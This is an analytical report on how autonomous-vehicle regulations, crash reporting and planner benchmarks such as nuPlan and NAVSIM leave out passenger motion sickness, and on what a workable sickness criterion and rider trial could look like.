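In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, and each member then decides whether to put it into national law.

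Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

The rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management and safety case, and on monitoring vehicles in use, than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Even without a numerical limit on motion sickness, a manufacturer could list it as a hazard in the safety case and explain how the software reduces it. Few are likely to do so voluntarily if their engineers regard temporary nausea as harmless, as seems probable.

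NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists the main parts of the draft global regulation:

- how the system drives
- how it interacts with users
- how the manufacturer manages safety
- how the manufacturer tests the system
- the safety case
- monitoring after launch

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a guidance document submitted in November 2026 covers much the same topics. Neither list has a separate heading for comfort, though the driving heading could cover a limit on everyday braking, and the heading for interaction with users could cover a passenger's request to stop.

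GlobalAutoRegs reports plans for at least two rounds of amendments to the rules. At a January 2026 session, China's representative described a national regulation based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

### Crash reports and safety studies

Since 2021, the US regulator NHTSA has required companies with self-driving vehicles to report crashes. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS comparison in the previous section, a company must report a crash if the automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of it. At first, companies had to report almost any physical contact, such as a vehicle scraping its underside while turning into a car park. They presumably did not have to report that a ride had made a passenger vomit if the vehicle had not touched anything.

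In June 2025 NHTSA raised the reporting thresholds, so companies no longer have to report many of the most minor crashes. In 2026 it asked for permission to collect reports for another three years, in a streamlined form that focuses more on "safety critical information". These changes make it easier to compare self-driving vehicles with human drivers, but they make the reports less likely to ever cover an unpleasant ride.

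Over about 50 million miles that Waymo's vehicles drove without a human driver, the IIHS study found 64 crashes that people would normally report to the police. IIHS reports that crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent per mile than among human drivers. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers judged that the crash would probably not have reached the police. This is sensible for a comparison with human drivers, who often would not report such a crash either. As a result, the count may leave out a sore neck after a minor collision, and it does not cover nausea after a trip without a crash.

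Waymo's vehicles ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often. Sudden braking by Waymo's vehicles could explain some of the difference, but so could the fact that Waymo's software controls its own following distance and not that of the driver behind. The figures also leave out hard stops with nobody close behind.

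Waymo's own crash comparisons use different methods, according to Teoh and colleagues. Some add an estimate of the crashes that human drivers never report. Others cover only more serious crashes, such as those in which an airbag went off or someone was badly hurt. These comparisons also measure crashes, so they don't show whether a safer vehicle causes more or less motion sickness than a human-driven taxi.

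The mileage figures would not be enough to calculate a sickness rate even if companies reported sick passengers. No national rule requires companies to publish how far their vehicles drive. Waymo does so voluntarily, but its driverless miles include many with nobody aboard. Calculating a sickness rate would require the number of rides with passengers, and preferably how long those rides lasted.

Companies may know more about motion sickness than these published figures suggest. The internal Waymo feedback described earlier included complaints about nauseating stop-and-start driving, but it doesn't show whether such complaints can delay a software release.

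### Comfort checks in research benchmarks

Researchers compare motion planners using benchmarks, which combine a fixed set of traffic situations with a common scoring method. The planners drive in simulation with no riders, so a comfort score can only be calculated from the vehicle's motion.

One such benchmark is nuPlan, from the self-driving company Motional. Its documentation, *nuplan-devkit*, describes three challenges. In the first, the planner proposes a path and scores higher for staying close to what an expert driver did, with no check for comfort. In the other two, the simulator moves the car as the planner directs, and the score includes comfort.

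The check consists of seven limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. A planner scores 1 if the car stays within all of them throughout the scenario and 0 otherwise. Motional chose the limits by examining how expert drivers drove, so they show roughly how hard those drivers braked and cornered. That is useful for spotting a planner that drives very differently from the experts, but it doesn't show how the experts' passengers felt.

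Some of the limits are generous. The car may corner at up to 4.89 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, which it would reach at 30 km/h in a bend with a radius of only 14 metres. Elsewhere in the same documentation, Motional labels scenarios with 1.5 to 3 m/s² "high lateral acceleration".

Comfort also has the smallest weight in the score, at 2. Avoiding near-collisions and making progress along the route each have a weight of 5, and keeping to the speed limit has a weight of 4. A planner that failed the comfort check every time but did everything else perfectly would still score 0.875 out of 1. (The documentation lists a weight of 5 for driving in the right direction, although its text treats this as a multiplier. If the weight counts, the score would be 0.905.) By contrast, hitting a pedestrian or leaving the road reduces the score for the whole scenario to zero.

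*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes a second benchmark that uses the same comfort limits. NAVSIM simulates the next four seconds of driving from the planner's proposed trajectory. Comfort again has a weight of 2, but out of 12, so a planner that failed only the comfort check would score 0.83.

In practice, the check hardly distinguishes one driver from another. Dauner and colleagues found that the recorded human drivers scored 99.9 out of 100 for comfort, as one would expect when the limits are based on human driving. But human drivers make plenty of passengers carsick, so a planner could match their score and still make passengers sick.

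A very simple planner that always drives straight ahead at a constant speed did even better, scoring 100. On a set of difficult scenes, it hit things or left the road so often that its overall score was only 22.4, but its comfort score was still perfect. This is because driving that way is comfortable, and collisions are counted in other parts of the score.

The second version of NAVSIM puts more emphasis on comfort and checks whether the planned motion follows smoothly from the car's recent motion. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* documents a version of this scoring for the open-source driving software Autoware. That version uses 1.5 seconds of past motion and 4 seconds of planned motion. The limits on acceleration, jerk and turning are the same as in nuPlan.

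Another new check compares each plan with the one before it. If the planner keeps changing how hard it plans to brake, its score falls. This could catch some of the hesitant stop-and-start driving that robotaxi riders have complained about. But a planner that sped up and slowed down every five seconds would pass if it had planned to do so all along.

### A sickening ride that passes

The half-hour 0.2 Hz wave from the dose calculation, which is predicted to make 10% of riders vomit, can be used to test these limits. Its acceleration peaks at 1 m/s² and its jerk at 1.26 m/s³, and the car's speed rises and falls by about 6 km/h every five seconds.

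The table compares this wave with the European, nuPlan and NAVSIM limits. The last column contains estimates for the slalom in which Irmak and colleagues deliberately made people carsick. These estimates assume a smooth wave at a steady 25 km/h.

| What the limit applies to | Limit | 0.2 Hz wave | Slalom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, standing or unbelted passengers** | | | |
| Combined horizontal acceleration | 2.4 m/s² | 1.0 | 4.0 (fails) |
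| Jerk | 5 m/s³ | 1.3 | 5.0 (borderline) |
| **nuPlan and NAVSIM** | | | |
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² | 1.0 | 0 |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² | 1.0 | 0 |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² | 0 | 4.0 |
| Jerk along the length of the car | 4.13 m/s³ | 1.3 | 0 |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Turning speed (yaw rate) | 0.95 rad/s | 0 | 0.58 |
| Change in turning speed (yaw acceleration) | 1.93 rad/s² | 0 | 0.72 |

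The wave passes every check, with less than half the acceleration and less than a third of the jerk that the strictest limits allow.

The slalom is better evidence than the 10%, which is not a forecast for a real taxi ride for the reasons given earlier, because people rode in the slalom and, with the windows covered, reached an average MISC score of 4.2. By these estimates, the slalom would count as comfortable in nuPlan and NAVSIM. Real steering is less smooth than a perfect wave, but the ride would still pass if the jerk were 60% higher than estimated. The European limit would rule out the slalom only in a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers.

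The emergency stop from the earlier example gets the opposite result. Braking at 6 m/s² immediately exceeds the nuPlan limit, so the scenario counts as uncomfortable, although the stop adds little to the dose from the half-hour wave. The check is a reasonable way to detect harsh braking, which can injure people, but the name "comfort" suggests that it covers more than that.

The simulations are also too short. NAVSIM's last four seconds, which is less than one cycle of the wave. The nuPlan simulations that Dauner and colleagues ran lasted 15 seconds, or three cycles. Longer simulations alone wouldn't change the result, because the checks use only the highest values. Every cycle of the wave has the same peak, so a car that passes after five seconds also passes after half an hour, by which time some of its riders may be ill.

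The wave would make almost no difference in nuPlan's first challenge, which compares positions. It moves the car at most 63 centimetres ahead of or behind where it would be at a steady speed, and a planner loses points for its average distance from the expert's path only if that distance exceeds 8 metres.

### Recording the motion without judging it

Some tools for developers record more detail about the motion. Autoware Foundation's *Planning Evaluator* calculates the average, lowest and highest jerk of each planned trajectory. Over whole cycles of the 0.2 Hz wave, the average is zero because positive and negative values cancel. The highest and lowest values are 1.26 and −1.26 m/s³, which most engineers would consider harmless.

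A test library from Foretellix, a supplier of software for testing automated driving, comes closer to what a sickness measure needs. When a car moves sideways within its lane to get past an obstacle, the library records the peak and standard deviation of the car's lateral acceleration. The standard deviation measures how much the acceleration varies, and according to the documentation, a higher value means rougher driving.

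For motion that averages zero, the standard deviation is the rms value used in the dose calculation without the frequency weighting. A slow sideways wave at 0.2 Hz and a rapid shake at 5 Hz would both have a standard deviation of 0.71 m/s² if they peaked at 1 m/s², although only the slow one is likely to make anyone sick. The figure also covers a single manoeuvre, so it doesn't measure the effect of many in a row.

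### Gentle driving can lower the score

A planner that slows down to prevent sickness may score lower in these benchmarks. The planner that Jain and colleagues tested covered only two thirds as much distance as the reference drive in the same time. In nuPlan, if an expert had driven at the faster pace, the slower planner would lose a third of its progress points, or about 10% of the maximum score. If both drives passed the comfort check, the slower one would get no extra points for making people much less sick.

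The scores do discourage harsh driving. Failing the comfort check lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the progress, so a planner that slowed down a little to stay within the limits would score higher. Once it was within them, driving even more gently would only lower its score.

NAVSIM measures progress against an estimate of how far a car could safely have gone, rather than how far the human driver went. The human drivers scored 88 out of 100 for progress on the difficult scenes and 85 on a broader set. A planner could beat those scores by driving faster than the people did, and its comfort score would stay the same until the car exceeded one of the seven limits.

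## Why is motion sickness left out of these tests?

No regulator seems to have explained publicly why its tests leave out motion sickness. Most likely, regulators wanted to prevent crashes and left comfort to the manufacturers. Researchers also point to practical obstacles, such as the lack of a validated standard and the effort that human trials take. These are good reasons not to set a pass mark for sickness, but weaker reasons not to record it. Companies study the problem but publish little of what they find.

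### Rules written to prevent crashes

The rules are the best evidence that regulators were thinking about crashes and injuries. American companies have to report collisions, and the European limit on acceleration protects passengers who might fall over. Asua and colleagues say that engineers likewise design driver assistance systems mainly for safety and traffic flow, "without paying too much attention to passenger comfort or motion sickness". This is an introductory remark rather than a finding, and it concerns cars that still have a driver. It is unknown whether regulators considered sickness and rejected it or never thought of it.

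Boucherat, a journalist, finds it easy to see in *Autonomous vehicle developers must prioritise motion sickness* how developers might play down something so "mundane" while they struggle with technology, law and how to make money. This is a guess, but a plausible one. Sickness is also less likely to be recorded than the effects of sudden motion. The hard braking that BGR described produced injury records, but a queasy rider usually goes home without reporting it.

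A focus on crashes can't explain the research benchmarks, because nuPlan and NAVSIM already include a comfort score.

### No agreed way to measure it

Researchers give the lack of a suitable standard as a reason for slow progress. Diels and colleagues point out that nobody has validated the ISO 2631-1 sickness formula for horizontal motion, rotation or the two combined. Some research teams also put the motion sensor on the floor near a rear passenger, while others put it on the front seat or at the car's centre of gravity, so two teams could test the same car and get different doses.

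Eliseo Miranda, a product lead at Motional, describes a similar gap in an article on Self Drive News. He says robotaxis have "really no industry-standard" for which situations matter most to riders.

This is a strong argument against a legal limit. If an authority refused to approve a vehicle because the formula predicted that 10% of riders would vomit, the manufacturer could fairly reply that the formula was made for ships. But Motional scores comfort in nuPlan without any evidence from passengers, so it could have added a sickness dose on an equally weak basis.

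Monica Jones, who led the Michigan research, says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *UofM Research Hopes to Eliminate That Queasy Feeling* that few studies had used cars, and that results from ships, aircraft and simulators were "not translating very well to road vehicles". This helps explain why the evidence is thin, but the more recent rides in Delft, Stuttgart and Wolfsburg have narrowed the gap, so thin evidence is now a weaker reason for leaving motion sickness out of the tests.

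### Short scenarios and no riders

The benchmarks probably leave out motion sickness in large part because their scenarios are too short for it to develop, although their developers have not said so. Even the susceptible passengers in Stuttgart took about nine minutes to feel sick, while a nuPlan scenario lasts 15 seconds and a NAVSIM clip lasts 4 seconds.

The lack of a rider who can feel ill only partly explains why simulations leave out motion sickness. A simulation has no pedestrian who can be hurt either, but the software still counts a collision when the car's outline touches the pedestrian's. It could calculate a sickness dose from the car's motion just as automatically. The difference is that everyone agrees what a collision means, while a dose only roughly predicts how people would feel.

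Neither explanation applies to vehicles on the road. A robotaxi drives for hours with people aboard, and Motional's *DriverlessEd Chapter 3* (2022) says the company logs every metre its vehicles travel. Regulators could ask for those logs to learn about slow, repeated braking.

### Riders differ, and trials take days

People vary so much in how easily they get motion sick that a test result depends heavily on who takes part. Testers can't easily put together a standard panel, because the usual susceptibility questionnaire appears inadequate for predicting sickness in naturalistic driving, according to earlier research noted in *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness*.

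Differences between riders also complicate the remedies. Researchers working with the car parts supplier ZF want a vehicle to detect when a passenger, such as a child in the back, begins to feel unwell, and to change how it drives. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Motion Sickness Meets Autonomous Adaptable Dynamics* raises the question of whether a change that helped the child would help the other passengers or might even make them sick. This is a serious problem for software that adapts to one rider, but it matters less in a comparison where the same people ride in both vehicles. Crash testers face a similar difficulty because people's bodies differ, and they manage with dummies in a few standard sizes.

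People who get sick can also be missing from research on other aspects of automated driving. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), two of 31 participants stopped because the simulator made them sick, and the researchers discarded all data from those two. None of the 15 people recruited for *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) reported being susceptible to simulator sickness. Leaving out people who get sick is reasonable in these studies, since neither was about sickness, but a field that mostly studies people who feel well will tend to underestimate motion sickness.

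Trials designed to make people sick are slow. In the TNO laboratory experiments, Bos and colleagues asked each participant to come on three days. They stopped a trial at MISC 7, partly so that people would come back and partly to avoid cleaning up vomit. Participants then stayed until they had recovered to a score of 2 or less, which took up to half an hour. The trials add up to as much as 83 hours of motion, not counting recovery. Smaller studies are quicker but less convincing. Huang and colleagues, who had 15 riders, write that the small sample and limited range of roads weakened their results.

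A company that often changes its software could hardly run such a trial for every version, but it could run one before a launch or a major change, for instance with the 20-minute Michigan test drive.

### Who notices in a test vehicle

Test drivers are probably poor stand-ins for passengers. They have to watch the road, so they can see a bend or a red light coming, while a passenger who is reading cannot. TNO's figures for ordinary drivers and passengers suggest how much this could matter, but neither group matches test drivers, who look ahead without controlling the car. People who easily get carsick may also avoid the job, and those who stay may get used to the motion. This is all inference, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of test drivers with reading passengers.

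Companies also have staff ride as passengers, and their reports can reveal sickness. The Waymo employee who "got very carsick" also wrote, according to Futurism, that they had almost pressed the button to make the car pull over. At Motional, team members log "bumps, jolts, and uncomfortable moments" during test rides, and engineers then look up what the vehicle was doing at the time. This works well for a lurch but badly for sickness, because nausea reported in the twelfth minute may come from ten minutes of stop-and-go traffic rather than from any single moment in the log. Even for discomfort in general, Motional has found it hard to identify the events that led up to a complaint, according to the Self Drive News article.

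Riders with mild symptoms may not complain at all. Diels and colleagues suggest that people may not even consciously notice some of the symptoms that make them uneasy, though this would be hard to prove and they offer no direct evidence. Companies also don't always ask about symptoms. Waymo's page on giving feedback lists nine things it likes to hear about, including driving behaviour, routing and app bugs, but not how the rider feels. Riders can write anything in the text box, and a complaint about nauseating braking would fit under driving behaviour, but someone who gets out with a slight headache would have to connect it to the ride without being prompted.

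Even vomiting is hard to interpret as a sign of motion sickness. Transport Topics lists it among the messes that passengers leave in robotaxis but gives no cause, and some of those passengers may have been drunk.

### Would the market solve the problem?

Some people in the industry argue that sick riders won't come back, so companies have good reason to prevent sickness without being told to. Motional writes that if a vehicle keeps jerking to a stop or tapping its brakes, the passenger may choose a human driver next time. Magnus Moore, a business developer at TNO, warns that sickness could stop people using automated cars (Awan, 2025, *TNO establishes Motion Comfort Institute to study passenger experience in automated vehicles*).

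Companies do respond to riders. The Information analysed internal feedback from more than 10,500 Waymo rides in the summer of 2019 and reports that such feedback is one way of evaluating the software. According to Futurism, riders had become markedly more satisfied since The Information's previous look at Waymo's data. More recently, Zoox changed its robotaxi's seating and lighting after feedback from riders (The Next Web, *Zoox redesigns its robotaxi interior ahead of commercial launch*, 2026). These examples give the market argument some support, though they don't show that fewer riders got sick.

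One reply is that customers can't compare companies because the data are private. Waymo did not have to give rider feedback to local regulators in 2019, and some riders had to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo self driving car taxi passenger feedback review*. J.D. Power's *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study* covers ride quality and comfort, but the company sells it by subscription. The Next Web (2022) reported that Waymo won a lawsuit to keep some safety and crash information secret. People who easily get carsick therefore have to find the gentlest robotaxi by trying them, which is unpleasant but possible, at least in a city with more than one service.

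A more serious difficulty is that companies may misread their own data, because star ratings are a crude signal. The Information reported that a Waymo rider gave four stars out of five after a trip with an apparent near-collision. A rider who got a headache could easily give a high rating too.

Averages per ride also underrepresent riders who get sick and leave. Suppose 100 people try a robotaxi. Ten feel sick on their first ride and never return, and the other 90 take ten rides each without trouble. Riders felt sick on only 1.1% of the 910 rides, but the company lost 10% of its customers. To find the problem, it would have to ask the people who stopped riding why they left.

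Riders who feel sick may not stop using a service, and there was no sign that they do in the survey by Metzulat and colleagues. If they put up with feeling ill, perhaps because the ride is cheap or they can't drive, a company loses little money by ignoring them. Operators could check whether riders who complain of nausea book again, but none seems to have published the results.

### The case for leaving it out

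There are good reasons to keep sickness out of a safety test. An authority can more easily explain and defend its decision on whether to allow a vehicle on the road if that decision rests on a few clear dangers. If comfort counts towards the same result, someone has to decide how to weigh nausea against risk. nuPlan's combined score already involves a choice of this kind.

A comfort score could also reward software for braking late. Bos and colleagues want driving software to filter out the most sickening accelerations, but they acknowledge that safety has to limit this filtering, particularly for braking.

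Waiting to brake reduces discomfort only when the hazard may turn out to be harmless, because a car that has to stop anyway must brake harder if it waits. Suppose a car can stop at once at a gentle 2 m/s², or wait and, if the hazard is real, stop at 6 m/s². For a stop from a given speed, the amount added to the sum of squares in the dose is proportional to the deceleration, so the late stop adds three times as much (ignoring the frequency weighting). If fewer than one in three hazards were real, a car that always waited would have a lower dose than one that stopped every time. The car that waited would also be much more likely to hit someone, as the Tempe crash shows.

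This incentive is stronger in shorter tests. One emergency stop barely changes the dose over half an hour, but it makes up nearly all of the dose in a four-second clip. Three seconds of braking at 6 m/s² give a dose of about 10 before weighting, compared with 1.4 for four seconds of the 0.2 Hz wave that would sicken riders over half an hour. Simply adding the dose to a benchmark like NAVSIM would therefore penalise the emergency stop and pass the ride that causes sickness.

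These arguments against including motion sickness in a safety score don't apply to measuring it separately, with no effect on whether the vehicle passes.

### Work that the public tests don't show

Sherman wrote that the industry's critics had "largely ignored" motion sickness. Safe Home Alabama's *Self-Driving Cars will Cause Motion Sickness ‘Often’ to ‘Always’, Study Finds* quotes Sivak calling it an important issue that had received little attention. These were fair descriptions in 2015, but they are now out of date for private research.

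Suppliers have worked on motion sickness for years. By 2019, one of ZF's main research aims was a system that would detect symptoms automatically (SAE International, 2019). ZF told Just Auto that about 60% of passengers in its research felt sick or had early symptoms, and that it uses its findings in algorithms that keep the vehicle's manoeuvres within set limits. Jaguar Land Rover had software to reduce motion sickness in 2020, according to Awan.

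Companies also share the cost of basic research. The TNO project of 2019 to 2021 included about 560 trials in the laboratory and on the road, and Bos and colleagues describe a second project on how sickness builds up, fades and changes with repeated exposure. Coventry University's *Preventing Motion Sickness in Automated Vehicles* explains that the partners in such projects usually investigate the causes together, and each company then develops proprietary remedies. This helps explain why outsiders hear more about the problem than about the solutions.

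TNO opened its Motion Comfort Institute in Soesterberg, the Netherlands, in August 2025. Nine automotive companies have taken part in TNO's joint projects, according to TNO's *Motion Comfort Institute*. The institute is looking for ways to detect sickness with cameras and heat sensors, and works with companies such as Google on navigation that avoids nauseating routes. TNO reported in 2024 that car makers were already using its model to predict what percentage of passengers would get sick from a given way of driving.

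TNO's broader claims need more caution because it sells this research to the companies it describes. Jelte Bos said in 2024 that all car manufacturers were working on the problem. In TNO (2025), Moore predicted that manufacturers would be "actively designing their cars to reduce motion sickness" within five years, which suggests that much of the work had not yet changed the cars. Both statements could be true, since manufacturers can research a problem long before they have a finished product.

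Motion sickness is neglected in both public testing and shared data. Khosravifard and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Prediction of Motion Sickness in Autonomous Vehicles Using Passenger Profiles*, report that there are no standardised benchmark datasets for detecting motion sickness, so they tested their method on data from an industrial research project. But Hess, Seiffer and colleagues, in *Reference Driving Scenarios to Support Research on Motion Sickness Mitigation*, have published a set of routes for research on sickness in automated vehicles, with both purpose-designed circuits and real roads. Teams can use the set to compare their planners on the same roads, but they also need sickness ratings from people who have ridden there to learn how passengers would feel.

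## What would a workable motion sickness criterion look like?

A workable criterion would compare the share of riders who reach a chosen symptom level on a set trip with the share who do so when careful human drivers make the same trip. It would count abrupt manoeuvres separately. European railways already score jolts separately from average comfort, although their standard leaves out motion sickness. Several groups in China are developing carsickness ratings for cars, and one has applied for a patent on a method for choosing test conditions for automated driving.

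### Trains and ships

The European standard EN 12299 turns a train's motion into comfort scores. Kufver, in *EN standard 12299 for evaluation of ride comfort for rail passengers*, explains the 2009 edition. To score average comfort, engineers record five minutes of motion and split it into 60 intervals of five seconds. They calculate the rms acceleration of every interval in each direction, keep only the fourth-highest value for each direction, and combine the three values:

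N = 6 × √(a_x² + a_y² + a_z²)

A ride with a score N below 1.5 counts as very comfortable, and one above 4.5 as very uncomfortable. If all three acceleration values are 0.3 m/s², N is about 3.1, which counts as "medium".

Kufver describes three imaginary five-minute rides that get the same score under this method. In the first, four of the 60 intervals reach 0.3 m/s² and the other 56 stay at 0.1. In the second, all 60 are at 0.3. In the third, three intervals reach 0.9 and the rest are at 0.3. A train could therefore shake its passengers violently three times in five minutes without affecting its score.

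The standard has separate formulas for jolts and for the start and end of curves. Researchers asked passengers to vote on how comfortable they were and fitted the formulas to their answers. One version for jolts is:

P = 16.62 × p + 27.01 × m − 37.0

P is the percentage of passengers who would vote "uncomfortable" or "very uncomfortable", with negative results counted as zero. m is the average sideways acceleration, and p is the difference between its highest and lowest values during the jolt. If m and p are both 1 m/s², about 7% of passengers would be uncomfortable. If p rises to 1.5 m/s², the share rises to 15%.

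A car criterion could use the rail standard's separate scores and percentage of people, but not its filter for average comfort, which removes motion below 0.4 Hz and with it most of the motion that makes people carsick. Kufver listed motion sickness as a gap in knowledge. The current edition, SIS's *Railway applications* (2024), still excludes it, along with limit values and discomfort from accelerating and braking. The standard's formulas may predict complaints about jolts well, but there is no reason to expect them to predict carsickness.

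Tilting trains show why the two problems need separate scores. These trains lean into bends, so passengers feel less sideways force and the train can go faster. In the experiment in *Motion sickness on tilting trains*, nobody got sick without tilt, but the train ran at 113 instead of 137 km/h, so a trip would take 21% longer. With 8 degrees of tilt, passengers got sicker when sensors on the front wheels detected each bend than when the train predicted bends from its position on the track. The predictive system also started and stopped the lean more quickly, so a more gradual lean was not better for passengers.

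Persson and Kufver write in *Strategies For Less Motion Sickness On Tilting Trains* that too much tilt can make sensitive passengers sick, while too little exposes them to uncomfortable sideways acceleration and jerk. Passing a test that limits only sideways acceleration would therefore be easier with the tilt that causes sickness. Bos and colleagues give a similar warning about cars that lean into corners.

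The ISO formula, which came from ship research, sets no limit and is less reliable for complicated motion. Bos and colleagues cite an experiment in which certain combinations of vertical waves caused "unexpectedly high" sickness. They add that a small motion may bother nobody on a ship but sicken people at the top of a tall building, where they don't expect it. This is another reason to test a car criterion on people in cars.

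### Carsickness ratings in China

China seems closest to having a public carsickness rating. 央广网's *新能源汽车“晕车”“伤眼”隐患将纳入标准化测评* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Liu Lu of China's Research Institute of Highway described plans for a standard, repeatable test. Liu's team selects people who easily get carsick and records their symptoms and heart rate. It also uses a test robot to imitate what a human body senses, and combines the results into one comfort score. Liu considers a standard especially important for electric taxis and ride-hailing cars because they carry so many passengers.

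The same article describes two other efforts. In January 2026 the China Automotive Engineering Research Institute and the German testing company TÜV Rheinland published a rating system that combines measurements with human trials. In May an industry alliance asked for comments on a draft method for testing carsickness in cars with "smart cockpits".

These efforts concern electric and connected cars in general, most of which have a human driver. With a combined score, buyers also can't tell whether a poor result came from the riders' symptoms, their heart rates or the robot. Heart signals have been poor at detecting sickness in new people, so it would be better to publish the riders' own ratings separately.

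The patent application deals directly with automated driving. 金融界 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported in December that a car research institute in Jiangsu had filed it in November. In the method, a lead car repeats a recorded drive from real cars following one another, and each vehicle under test follows it from the same starting conditions. Engineers keep a traffic situation for the test only if, on at least two measures of motion, the vehicles differ enough from one another and each behaves consistently from run to run.

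This would help because traffic is different on every drive. But a situation that reveals clear differences between vehicles may be rare on real roads or not very sickening, so a test that used only such situations could exaggerate small differences. The method as summarised also measures only speeding up and braking, and would need a counterpart for cornering.

### Which riders, and on what trip

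MISC 6, where nausea begins, is a practical criterion because most experiments already stop there. A rider who gets out at 6 has met the criterion, so researchers don't have to guess how ill that person would have become. MISC 4, which means fairly strong dizziness, headache or similar symptoms, is a better guide to whether people can read or work. Researchers can report both levels from the same rides.

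The choice of riders can determine the result. Graz University of Technology is recruiting people for a simulator study of comfort and perceived safety in driverless buses, and excludes anyone prone to travel sickness or nausea, according to News.at's *TU Graz erforscht Sicherheitsempfinden in fahrerlosen Bussen* (2026). That is sensible for a study of perceived safety, but a sickness test with the same rule would underestimate how many people get sick. Suppose 20% of the public are highly susceptible, and 40% of them would reach MISC 6 on a trip, compared with 2.5% of everyone else. Across the whole public, 10% would reach MISC 6, but a test that excluded the highly susceptible would find only about 2.5%.

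Testing only susceptible people, as Liu's team does, would overstate the share of the public who would get sick. To estimate that share, testers would need a group whose MSSQ scores are distributed like the population's. Even such a group would leave out children, although Bos and colleagues note that susceptibility seems to peak before puberty.

Test riders should read or use a tablet, because companies promote self-driving vehicles partly by saying that riders can do these things. They should sit in the seat with the worst view of the road ahead, such as a backward-facing one if the vehicle has it. Bos and colleagues say that only a few studies have looked at how seat direction and reclining affect sickness, so testers can't reliably use a front-seat result to estimate sickness in other seats.

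The trip should last at least half an hour, since the Delft simulator seemed as sickening as the road for the first 13 minutes. It should include bends, stop-and-go traffic and faster roads. If traffic varies too much, testers could use a lead car or replay a road drive on a small test track, as Harmankaya and colleagues did. Sickness scores every few minutes would also show whether riders recover on straight stretches. Researchers who study tilting trains have accounted for such recovery with a dose that decreases over time.

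### A fixed limit or a human driver?

A fixed limit is easier to understand, but human drivers might not meet it. On the Delft road drive, eight of the 47 riders (17%) had to stop because of sickness, even though a person was driving and the researchers had left out the most susceptible people. This drive would have failed a rule that no more than 10% of riders may reach MISC 6.

Comparing the software with human drivers on the same route accounts for the route's difficulty. The same people would ride with the software and with a human driver on different days, in random order. Testers should use several careful drivers, because any one driver might be unusually smooth or rough.

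Only riders who get sick on one ride but not the other help show a difference. If software and human drivers were equally sickening, each of these riders would be equally likely to get sick with either. The chance that five out of five got sick only with the human driver would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If 17% of riders get sick with human drivers and none do with the software, it takes about 30 riders to find those five. Showing a difference takes many more riders if the software is only slightly gentler.

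The comparison with human drivers also has a weakness, because software that does no worse could still make one rider in six ill. Publishing the share of riders who get ill with each, as well as the difference, would therefore be useful.

### How many riders does it take?

Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of riders would reach MISC 6. It would need to test at least 29 randomly chosen riders and have none of them reach that level. If the true share were 10%, each rider would have a 90% chance of staying below MISC 6, and the chance that all 29 did so would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, which is under the 5% limit. With 28 riders, the chance would be 5.2%.

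If one rider reaches MISC 6, the company needs a larger group. The table shows the group size needed for each number of sick riders allowed, and how likely a vehicle is to pass if the true share of riders who get sick is 2% or 5%.

| Riders | Most who may reach MISC 6 | Chance of passing if the true share is 2% | Chance of passing if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 56% | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 77% | 32% |
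| 61 | 2 | 88% | 41% |
| 76 | 3 | 93% | 47% |

The smallest test is cheap, but a very gentle vehicle would fail it almost half the time. A company confident in its software would do better to pay for 76 riders. It must choose the number before the trial starts, because adding riders after a bad result makes a pass by chance more likely.

The calculation assumes that the riders are independent, so ten people who take three rides each don't count as 30 riders. The result also applies only to the kind of people and trip tested, so 29 students feeling fine on a motorway doesn't show that pensioners would feel fine in a hilly town.

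### A report in two parts

The first part of the report would give the three-axis dose for normal driving and, where the company has run a trial, the share of riders who got sick. The second would list abrupt events, such as braking or jerk above nuPlan's existing limits. For each event, an independent reviewer would use the vehicle's records to check whether there was a real hazard and whether the vehicle could have detected it early enough to brake gently.

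Testers would report a justified emergency stop without penalizing it, so developers would have no incentive to make the software brake late. They would also exclude the stop from the dose for normal driving. Excluding it matters most for vehicles that drive smoothly, because one emergency stop can more than double a low dose.

The record should still include justified stops, because a vehicle that makes far more of them than human drivers do on the same roads may be noticing hazards too late. Some cases, like the Waymo that braked for a cat, will remain unclear, and the report should list them as unclear.

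These invented figures show what such a report might contain:

| 30-minute trip, riders reading | Self-driving vehicle | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Average travel time | 32 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Riders who reached MISC 6 | 2 of 61 | 7 of 61 |
| Dose in normal driving | 20 | 25 |
| Justified abrupt events per 1,000 km | 3 | 2 |
| Unjustified abrupt events per 1,000 km | 4 | 1 |

This vehicle passes the 10% test but brakes unnecessarily four times as often as the human drivers, which a single comfort score might not show.

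The car rating programme ASEAN NCAP already counts abrupt events. Its *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving Assistance* (2026) sets out a road test, scored out of 100, for systems that a human driver supervises. The car loses one point each time it brakes or steers in a way the driver did not expect, up to three points, so events after the third don't affect the score. In stop-and-go traffic, a car gets full marks if it follows the vehicle ahead without the driver's help, and the test doesn't measure motion sickness.

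### Checking software updates without new riders

A company can calculate a motion sickness dose for every software update, but it can't recruit 61 people each time. To make the dose meaningful, researchers would first test riders under several driving styles, from gentle to rough, and measure how the share who get sick rises with the dose. They would then check that relationship on software they hadn't used to derive it.

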